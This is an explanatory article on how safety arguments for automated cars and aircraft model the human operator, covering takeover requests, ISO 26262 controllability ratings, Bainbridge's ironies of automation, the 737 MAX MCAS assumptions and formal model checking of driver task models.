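# Operator adaptation and human takeover in verified automation

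## What does a safety argument assume about its human operator?

A safety argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write such arguments for cars, aircraft, chemical plants and, more recently, AI systems. Many of these arguments assume that a person, the operator, will watch the machine or take control when it fails. Operator adaptation is the change in that person's behaviour once the machine is familiar. People come to trust it, watch it less, accept more risk and lose practice at the work it now does for them. An operator who did well in the tests behind the safety argument may therefore do worse after a year of using the machine.

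Mercedes-Benz has offered a system, Drive Pilot, that steers the car and keeps its distance while the driver reads something on the central display. According to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), it was the first fully certified system of its class in 2022, at up to 60 km/h, and by 2025 an updated version worked at up to 95 km/h under certain conditions across the German motorway network.

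Now the lane markings disappear at unannounced roadworks. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' approval rules for automated lane keeping, requires the system to issue a takeover request when it detects the problem. This request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", signals that the human must resume control. Anything the driver was reading on the car's display must also switch off. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings it to a standstill. Unless there is a severe failure, this manoeuvre must not begin until ten seconds after the request. A car that holds its speed for those ten seconds covers about 264 metres.

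The regulation requires the active system to manage all situations, including failures. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop by itself beforehand. The safety claim still depends on the driver in three ways. First, a request has to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and how much time is sufficient depends on the people taking over. Second, after a severe failure the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, and it then has to aim only to return control safely to the driver. Third, once a request is under way, the system may switch off when the driver has taken hold of the wheel and, for example, looks mainly at the road ahead. Safety then depends on whether the driver has understood the scene, which a camera pointed at the eyes can't establish.

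### Supervisors and fallbacks

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Two of them matter most here.

- **Partial automation (Level 2):** the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. A separate United Nations regulation, on driver control assistance systems, puts those systems at this level because they can perform only parts of the driving task.
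- **Conditional automation (Level 3):** the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The motorway car above belongs here.

At both levels the driver is the human fallback, the person the system relies on to take control when the automation fails or reaches its limits. At Level 2 the driver is also a supervisor, who has to notice the problem, perhaps without any warning. A safety argument for one role needs different evidence from a safety argument for the other. As Halin and colleagues point out, features switch on and off during a drive, so the fixed level on the specification sheet is a poor guide to what the driver has to do at a given moment.

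Manufacturers and regulators are moving in different directions on Level 3. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving it for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in China in 2025 and that the industry ministry published a mandatory standard in August 2026. The standard, due to take effect in July 2027, will require every Level 3 system there to monitor whether its driver is able to take over. The fallback driver therefore still matters, and where Level 3 recedes, more of the problem shifts to the supervising driver of Level 2.

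For either kind of driver two durations decide the outcome. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first effective control input. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fault has disabled the car's automatic braking and that a stationary lorry stands 200 metres ahead when the request sounds. At speed $v$ and with braking at $a$, a car needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. At 95 km/h (26.4 m/s) and 6 m/s², that is 58 metres. The driver can thus let 142 metres go by before braking, and the time budget is

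$$T = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{200 - 58}{26.4} \approx 5.4 \text{ seconds.}$$

### Verification as a conditional claim

The calculation amounts to a small proof that if the driver brakes at 6 m/s² or harder within 5.4 seconds, the car stops short of the lorry. The proof is still valid when a driver needs eight seconds to start braking, but it doesn't cover that case, and the car reaches the lorry after 7.6 seconds.

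Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system has some property, always has this shape. Engineers describe the machine $M$, the environment $E$ and the human $H$, and prove that the three running together satisfy a property $\varphi$, provided that the environment and the human stay within the sets of behaviours the engineers have allowed for:

$$E \in \mathcal{E} \ \text{ and } \ H \in \mathcal{H} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad M \parallel E \parallel H \models \varphi.$$

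The set $\mathcal{H}$ is the operator model, the description of human behaviour that the analysis uses. Wang and Pinto (2023), who work on aviation, divide verification models into the same three parts (machine, environment and human) in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, and consider the human part considerably the hardest to model. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and they can model the environment from what they know of the application. To model the human, they would need to include factors such as trust, boredom, complacency and vigilance, which researchers understand qualitatively but struggle to define precisely or measure directly. Wang and Pinto also observe that safety analysis has traditionally considered the operator only as something that mitigates the machine's hazards, even though "humans fail too".

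The most ambitious current programme for proofs of this kind comes from AI safety. In a position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, and that testing alone can't produce one. Their framework has three components:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it;
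- a **safety specification**, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which supplies a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The words "relative to the world model" make this a conditional claim, like the one about the lorry. Under the definition, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. If a person's reaction determines whether someone gets hurt, the world model therefore needs to include an operator model.

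Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and readable by humans. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The modeller specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to establish safety for every one. This is sensible because it doesn't require predicting what people will do, but it leaves the modeller with an awkward choice about how big to make the set. In the lorry example, safety can be proved for all takeover times up to 5.4 seconds, but not if the set also includes a ten-second takeover or a driver who has fallen asleep, because the lorry crashes in at least one of those cases. The modeller is therefore under pressure to draw the set just narrowly enough for the proof to succeed, and evidence about drivers is then needed to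 tell whether the set is realistic.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much errors in the world model can weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in ten thousand and ten thousand steps, that comes to about 37%, so even small errors add up over a long period of use. The bound also requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for the whole period, so an estimate from the first month of ownership isn't enough if drivers behave differently in the second year.

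The framework allows for people changing their behavior under a guarantee. One of its examples is an autonomous car that completes a million test miles without an intervention. The inference from those miles might stop holding if other motorists get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The framework's general answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. It proposes that software check the assumptions while the system runs and switch to a backup when they fail. This seems right for an assumption like "the lane markings are visible". "The driver will brake within 5.4 seconds if asked" is harder to check because it concerns the future, and a monitor can only look for signs of it. The United Nations regulation uses such signs, counting the driver as available if at least two indicators,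 such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds.

### The rate of harm

Since no operator model can promise that the person always succeeds, many safety arguments turn to probabilities. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed test cars that carry a human supervisor. They treat car and supervisor as one combined system, whose total failure rate includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to rescue the situation. In general form:

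$$\text{rate of harm} = \text{rate of situations needing intervention} \times \text{probability that the operator misses them.}$$

The second factor is the miss probability, and "misses" covers every way of failing to prevent the harm: not noticing, reacting too late, or doing the wrong thing. If a car needs rescuing once every 10,000 km and its supervisor misses one case in a hundred, harm occurs once every million kilometres. (The product leaves out harm from other sources, such as a needless intervention that causes a crash of its own.)

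Engineers usually measure the probability that the operator misses a failure once, in a simulator or on a test track, and then treat it as a constant. The car industry builds such a judgement into certification through its controllability classes, which grade how easily drivers can avert harm. If the miss probability is constant, the rate of harm is proportional to the machine's failure rate, so halving the failure rate also halves the harm.

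There are good reasons to doubt that the probability of an accident is the same in every mile, because cars under test keep changing and so does the person at the wheel. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, studied what one can infer about a car's safety from the miles it has driven. They defend the constant probability assumed by the simplest statistical models as a first approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. But they expect that an improvement in the automation "most likely reduces" the supervisor's ability to step in when needed. A driver who is less aware of the surrounding traffic detects fewer dangers, and a driver who trusts the car is slower to believe that a danger calls for action.

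They add a less obvious point, which holds even for a supervisor who never changes at all. The miss probability is an average over kinds of failure,

$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of failures of kind $i$ and $p_i$ the chance of missing one of that kind. Each software update alters the shares. If engineers remove the blatant failures first, which seems likely since these are the easiest to find, the ones that remain are harder for a person to catch, and $p$ goes up.

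Koopman and Osyk reach a similar conclusion by considering the supervisor. They argue that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so supervision gets harder as the automation matures. They therefore say a safety case for road testing should show that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and handles failures adequately, and that a human can effectively supervise the pattern of failures. The last condition is unusual because a car could stop meeting it by becoming more reliable. Neither paper settles how large the effect is, but both argue that the failure rate and the miss probability are linked. A safety argument that multiplies a new failure rate by an old miss probability ignores this link.

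### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of the link comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. According to Bainbridge, designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator away, but they leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both abilities.

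Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge writes that after a long period of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. Operators find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the driver in the lorry example has 5.4 seconds.

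Operators are also unreliable monitors. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Deliberately raising the failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge holds that the plant should not be built.

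Automation leaves the operator responsible for the rare hard cases while taking away their practice and their reasons to watch. Better automation makes those cases rarer and the effect stronger, which is why Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and parts of it apply only loosely to cars. A motorway gives a driver more to look at than a quiet control panel does, so the half-hour limit may not apply to drivers unchanged. Drivers are worse off in other respects, since hardly any car owner will ever train in a simulator, whereas a plant can send its operators to one every few months. The mechanism is plausible enough that leaving it out of a safety argument should require evidence, about three changes in particular.

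People who feel protected by a system may take more risk, for example by using it in conditions they would otherwise avoid. After a long run without failures, people check the machine less often than its failure rate warrants. People who seldom do the task by hand become worse at it. Less checking and less skill both raise the miss probability. Extra risk-taking can raise both factors of the product, since a driver who uses the system in weather it handles badly also creates more situations that need a rescue.

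## How do certification rules put a number on the human's response?

In the car industry, an estimate of the miss probability usually enters the safety argument before engineers have finished designing the system. The rules are in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers harm from malfunctioning electronics. Under Part 3 (ISO, 2018), engineers list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and grade each of these hazardous events on three scales.

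- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries that the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Anything that takes up more than 10% of operating time, such as motorway driving, is E4.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and grades the ability of the people involved, chiefly the driver, to avoid harm by reacting in time.

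Together the grades give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D has the strictest requirements for design and testing, with a target of fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per hundred million operating hours. Below A is "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

The rating determines how low the machine's failure rate must be, so that rate isn't one of the three scales. In terms of the earlier formula for the rate of harm, engineers take the miss probability as given and work back to how often the machine may fail. If their estimate of the miss probability is too low, the machine's target will be too lenient.

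ISO attaches percentages to the controllability classes. Each percentage is the share of average drivers, or of other people in traffic, who could avoid the harm.

| Class | Share able to avoid the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | no figure | the radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1, simply controllable | more than 99% | the steering column locks as the car pulls away |
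| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | the engine cuts out in a fast bend |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | less than 90% | the brakes fail |

Read as miss probabilities, C1 is below 1%, C2 is between 1% and 10%, and C3 is anything above that. Engineers then look up the combination of grades. For the worst injuries, S3, the levels come out as follows, with the most common situations on the left:

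| | E4 | E3 | E2 | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | D | C | B | A |
| C2 | C | B | A | QM |
| C1 | B | A | QM | QM |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the safety integrity level, which is to add the digits of the severity, exposure and controllability classes. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Making a dangerous situation one class easier for the driver to control therefore lowers the total as much as making it one class rarer, and in both cases one class represents roughly a factor of ten.

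If a lane-centring system steers too little, the car could drift off a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and hit something solid. The injuries could be fatal (S3), and people drive on such roads all the time (E4). For the same steering system and road, the required level then depends on how many drivers would catch the drift. If fewer than 90% would, the hazard is C3 and the system must meet level D. If engineers believe that 95% would, level C is enough, and if they believe that more than 99% would, level B is enough.

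In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) assessed this hazard and four others for the US road safety regulator. Because they had seen several reports of drivers misusing partial automation, they rated Level 2 twice, once for designs that make sure the driver stays engaged and once for designs that don't. They rated four of the five hazards B with an engaged driver and D without one. The fifth, steering too much, was D in both cases, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver too little time to respond.

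A good rating can also change what engineers build. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) observes that when a driver would notice a failure quickly, it can be reasonable to focus on making the fault detectable instead of preventing it. This is sensible while drivers are attentive, but if they later become less attentive, the car has weaker protection against the fault and fewer drivers are ready to respond to it.

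### What twenty participants can prove

Much of the rating is opinion rather than measurement, despite the percentages. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes the classification as left to the skills and mental models of technical experts, whose ratings differ between experts and even for the same expert on different occasions. As a safeguard, the standard requires engineers to choose the higher class when there is reasonable doubt.

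C2 also has a practical test. A manufacturer puts 20 people through the failure, for example on a test track, and if all 20 meet the pass criteria, the result counts as appropriate evidence for a C2 rating. The number comes from a code of practice for driver assistance systems that RESPONSE 3, a European research project, published in 2006. The code reports that 20 valid data sets per scenario can give a basic indication of validity, and ISO adopted this.

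What the test proves follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of all drivers can handle the failure. If the participants are a random sample, the chance that $n$ of them all handle it is $p^n$. The usual 95% confidence level rules out any value of $p$ that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. For 20 participants the lowest value to survive is

$$p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.861.$$

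So 20 passes out of 20 support a success rate of about 86%. ISO rounds this down to 85%. But C2 begins at 90%, so a perfect score in the accepted test is still compatible with a true rate in the C3 range, where up to 14% of drivers would fail to avoid the harm. To support 90% a manufacturer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4,$$

which means 29 straight passes. A single failure raises the requirement to 46 participants. For 99% the same formula gives 299 straight passes.

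It would be unfair to conclude that the test is too easy. The next table gives the chance of a perfect score at different true success rates.

| True share of drivers who can cope | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of 29 out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 4% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% | 5% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

A feature that 95% of drivers can handle, which is comfortably C2, fails the 20-person test almost two times in three. A pass is therefore real evidence, and a company that expects a borderline result has little reason to bother. On the other hand, the 95% confidence applies to a single run of the test. If a team tests three variants of a warning, each of which only 85% of drivers can handle, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 11%. (The word "valid" matters too, since a team that throws out awkward runs no longer has a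 random sample.)

C1 is the bigger problem. ISO acknowledges that a test to show that 99% of drivers cope may need too many participants to be feasible, and it allows expert judgement instead. In the lane-centring example, C1 gives the largest reduction in what the machine must achieve, from D to B, and that reduction can rest on expert judgement, the weakest kind of evidence about the human.

### Which driver does the rating describe?

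Even 299 passes would apply only to people like the participants, as they were on the day of the test. ISO tells engineers to assume a driver who is fit to drive (not tired, for example), holds a licence and obeys the law, including the duty of care towards others. The classes don't account for how long the driver has owned the car or how much the driver trusts it. A trial participant has typically known the system for about an hour and has some idea that the experimenters are interested in what happens next, whereas an owner may have used it every working day for a year without seeing it fail.

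Drivers' adaptation to the system can change the rating. Suppose 95% of drivers catch the drift in their first week and 88% catch it after a year. The hazard has moved from C2 to C3, and a system built to level C now needs level D, although nothing in the car has changed. Exposure can also change if owners start using the system on roads or in weather they avoided at first.

Engineers must record the driver actions they have assumed and validate those assumptions on the finished vehicle. This requirement is useful, but the validation happens before the sale, when nobody has used the product for a year. To address this, engineers could run the same test on people who have driven the previous version for a year. This looks practical for C2, with 29 participants, but it is no more feasible for C1 than the original test.

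The RESPONSE code's successor, *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022), does raise the issue. It gives developers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems 155 questions to work through. The question on controllability sign-off covers whether the developer has considered how drivers' behaviour adapts to the system's limits over time. Other questions, for after the launch, cover loss of driving skill, misuse and over-trust. These are the right questions, but "no" can be an acceptable answer to any of them, and a developer who skips one is only urged to write down why. The code also doesn't specify how long a period of use to test or how much change would reopen the rating.

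Somebody has to keep checking a rating that can expire. More generally, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, require that a safety argument for automated vehicles come with mechanisms to monitor and update it after deployment. In their experience, the car industry more often treats the argument as something to finish at the end of development.

ISO 26262 deals better with drivers who are allowed to look away. Its examples of C3 include a highly automated function whose driver is "not in the loop", and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards. Becker and colleagues also rated all five of their hazards D at Level 3. So the rating at Level 3 includes little credit for a quick takeover by the driver. Level 2 is more difficult because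 the law requires the driver to watch the road, and the standard assumes drivers obey the law. An engineer who applies that assumption strictly can give credit for the driver's attention even though many real drivers have stopped watching the road.

The most recent critique of this assumption is *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026). It argues that the controllability classes "presuppose an attentive driver" and so can't apply directly to Levels 4 and 5, which have no driver. It proposes supplementing controllability with measures that include "transferability", the car's ability to hand over to its own fallback system in time. The paper is right about the presupposition, although it quotes the standard's definition as referring to the reactions of "the driver", when the definition covers everyone involved. But its remedy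 is for cars without a driver, and in a Level 2 car the question is how attentive the driver still is. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) comes closer to this case, calling for controllability to be re-examined where human and machine share control.

### Foreseeable misuse

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. But a car can lose its way when lane markings disappear at unannounced roadworks, even if every component is working as designed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards of this kind, which come from insufficiencies in the system's specification or performance. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted.

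The standard distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can set off the hazard, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a Level 2 driver who is reading messages is in no position to correct the car when it fails to detect roadworks, even though the reading didn't cause that failure. Engineers are supposed to look for both kinds in advance and reduce the risk, for instance with a driver monitoring system. Manufacturers must also keep watching for new hazards once the cars are on the road.

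This partly answers the complaint about the model driver, because it includes the inattentive driver in the analysis. ISO 26262 by itself offers less help, though it does require engineers to consider foreseeable misuse and gives driving too close to the car in front as an example. But under ISO 21448 the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard gives no percentage to replace the ones above. The idea of misuse also fits some kinds of adaptation better than others. Reading messages at the wheel is easy to list as misuse. But a driver who checks the mirrors slightly less each month, and takes half a second longer to believe that something is wrong, is responding normally to a system that has worked every day, not misusing it.

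### The pilots in the 737 MAX safety assessment

Aircraft certification has no controllability classes, but it uses assumptions about the crew for the same purpose. Manufacturers classify each failure by its effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. By common practice, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. If manufacturers can rely on pilots to deal with a failure, they classify its effects as less severe.

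Boeing made such a judgement about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when its angle of attack, the angle at which it met the oncoming air, was high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

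The most useful account of what Boeing assumed is the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report numbered ASR-19-01 by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Boeing told the investigators that it had relied on four assumptions, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure;
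- countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength;
- the pilot acts immediately to reduce the force needed on the controls, for example by re-trimming the aircraft;
- trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

On this basis, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Its pilots had also tried the failure in an engineering simulator. The test team moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. The team didn't simulate the cause of the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading, which actually set MCAS off, also triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and it activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Neither the simulation nor the safety assessment that the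 NTSB reviewed included the false reading or these warnings.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff, and his airspeed and altitude readings were wrong. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered every push until the last few, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died.

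A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and flipped the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. They turned the trim back on, saw the problem return, cut it off again and flew on to their destination by hand.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for such failures, which told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the difference between the sensor readings reached 59 degrees shortly after takeoff. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the end of the flight, which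 suggests somebody had turned the trim back on. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The crews did much of what the assumptions expected. The Lion Air pilots re-trimmed repeatedly, in line with the third assumption, and the Ethiopian pilots reached for the switches in the procedure. But the assumptions described each action on its own and required it immediately, whereas the crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered while holding a heavy control column. Three crews responded to the fault in three different ways, and the NTSB found that none of them matched the assumptions. Three flights are far too few to estimate a miss probability, but they are enough to show that immediate recognition wasn't a safe assumption. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in an NTSB statement that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". He added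 that the report is about the certification process and doesn't analyse what the pilots did.

This case differs from that of the driver who has grown used to lane centring. The NTSB's explanation does not include complacency after a long reliable run, and the pilots had little chance to get used to MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The operator model was wrong from the first day, which is arguably worse for a safety argument because it means the initial estimate of how operators respond can be far off before any adaptation, even for professionals who train in simulators.

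The board made seven recommendations. It said that wherever Boeing and other airliner makers had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, they should consider every alert that could accompany it. It also called on the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those tools into its rules. The FAA should then set standards for displays that show crews which action to take first, and require those displays on aircraft. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

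FAA (2021) describes the emergency order that grounded the MAX after the second crash and the design issues that Boeing had to address before it could return to service. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Safety assessments of significant design changes must now consider realistic pilot response times, and manufacturers must disclose any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Congress exempted the two remaining MAX versions that month, in return for an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

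In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, along with guidance that replaced the 1988 circular the NTSB had examined. The rule mainly covers equipment failures, especially ones that stay hidden until a second failure occurs, so it only partly meets the NTSB's request for validated assumptions about pilots. "Realistic" in the 2020 Act is a clear improvement on "immediate" in the old guidance, but someone still has to determine what is realistic for an ordinary crew facing several alarms at once.

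## What does a formal proof with a human in the model show?

Boeing described each pilot action separately in its assumptions, and its safety assessment left out the alarms that accompany a false sensor reading. Model checking uses a computer to search through combinations of such events. Engineers describe the machine, its surroundings and the operator's procedure in a formal language, and a program examines every situation the three can reach together.

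Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review of the field, illustrate such models with a light that has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A state is a complete assignment of values to the variables. The switch positions determine whether the light is on, so there are four states. A transition is a step from one state to the next, in this case the flip of a switch. Suppose somebody claims that the light is on whenever switch 1 is up. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, the claim is

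$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{switch 1 up} \rightarrow \text{light on}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "in every state along every possible run". The program starts with both switches down and tries every flip from every state it reaches. After a flip of switch 1 the light is on. After a flip of switch 2 as well, the light is off while switch 1 is still up. The claim is false, and this sequence of two flips is a counterexample. When a search runs out of new states without finding a violation, the claim is proved for the model.

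Model checking covers every possible run, whereas ordinary testing covers only the runs somebody tries. However, the number of states multiplies with each new variable, and forty yes-or-no variables already allow about a trillion states. Theorem proving, the main alternative, is less sensitive to size, but an expert has to guide each proof and is less likely to find a problem nobody anticipated.

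### A driver written as a task model

Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, applied the method to a driver whose car has cruise control. The car approaches a traffic light through seven positions, from "very very far" to "at the intersection", and can be stopped, slow, moderate or fast. About halfway, another car may merge from a ramp. Releasing the accelerator slows the car by two speed levels per position, and braking stops it within one position. With cruise control on, the car doesn't drop below the set speed unless the driver brakes or switches the system off.

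The driver model is written in the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a language based on task analysis, a method human factors engineers use to describe what an operator has to do. The driver's goals are to drive at the desired speed, avoid merging traffic and respond to the light. Each goal is an activity, which breaks down into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a pedal. An activity can have three kinds of condition.

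- **A precondition** must be true before the activity starts. The driver responds to the traffic light only when it isn't green and the car is close to it.
- **A repeat condition** allows the activity to run again. The driver keeps adjusting the speed as long as no car is merging and the light is either green or still some way off.
- **A completion condition** ends the activity. Accelerating ends when the car reaches the desired speed, or earlier if the driver has to deal with the light or the traffic.

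Decomposition operators determine how the parts of an activity fit together. Some come in two versions, only one of which allows the parts to overlap in time.

| Operator | Which parts the person carries out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ord | all, in the listed order | a landing checklist, line by line |
| and | all, in any order | the same checklist, out of sequence |
| or | at least one | keep to the desired speed by accelerating, slowing down or holding steady |
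| optor | any number, including none | the driver's three goals |
| xor | exactly one | slow down by easing off the pedal or by switching off cruise control |
| sync | all at the same moment | press the cruise button while releasing the pedal |

Every activity and action is ready, executing or done. A ready activity starts executing when its parent activity is executing, the operator permits it and its precondition is true. If its completion condition is already true, it becomes done without executing. Once its parts have finished, the activity either repeats or becomes done, depending on its conditions. It returns to ready when the parent repeats or resets. Software translates the task description into the model checker's language, and the driver's 168 lines became 439. The model then represents the driver's progress through the task as variables, alongside the car's speed and the colour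 of the light.

### How a rule-following driver runs a red light

The property to verify was that the car never reaches the intersection while moving when the light is red:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{at the intersection} \wedge \text{moving} \wedge \text{light red}).$$

The search produced a counterexample with seven states.

1. The car is far away and slow, the light is green, and the driver wants to go at moderate speed.
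2. The driver presses the accelerator, and the car reaches moderate speed.
3. The driver switches on cruise control and releases the pedal.
4. The driver changes nothing. At the ramp, another car wants to merge.
5. The driver accelerates to let it in behind. The car is now fast and close to the light, which turns yellow.
6. The driver releases the pedal to roll to a stop. The car slows down, and the light turns red.
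7. The driver feels the car slowing and keeps rolling. But the car holds its cruise speed and enters the intersection.

The driver follows every rule in the task model. Without cruise control the plan would have worked, because a fast car drops to slow in one position and stops in the next. But this car has no cruise indicator, so the driver can infer that cruise control is on only if the car isn't slowing down while the foot is off the pedal. In step 6 the car slows from fast to its cruise speed, so the driver's only cue is misleading.

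Bolton and colleagues then added an indicator light to the car and changed the driver model to use it. The driver now checks the light before rolling to a stop and, if it is on, switches off cruise control while releasing the pedal. With both changes, the property held in every reachable state.

According to Bolton and colleagues, such a proof guarantees safety only if the model represents the real system well and the operators keep to the behaviour in the task model. In the earlier notation, the task model generates the set $\mathcal{H}$. The driver has choices and the search covers all of them, but after the redesign every driver in $\mathcal{H}$ looks at the indicator. An owner might stop looking after a few months, because on most days the car slows down when it should. The proof doesn't cover that owner, so the old counterexample is possible again.

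Bolton and colleagues point out that they found the flaw only because the modelled driver doesn't remember having switched on cruise control. If they had given the driver a memory, the search would have missed it. A forgetful operator model can therefore be more useful for finding hazards than one that is as faithful as possible to a competent person.

### Adding mistakes

A modeller can add mistakes by hand, but then the search covers only the mistakes the modeller thought of. *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)* (Bolton and Bass, 2017) describes software that generates mistakes automatically. Wherever the task calls for an action, the modelled person may perform it, leave it out, repeat it or do something else. A counter limits the total number of mistakes. Analysts start at zero and raise the limit until the property fails or they are satisfied.

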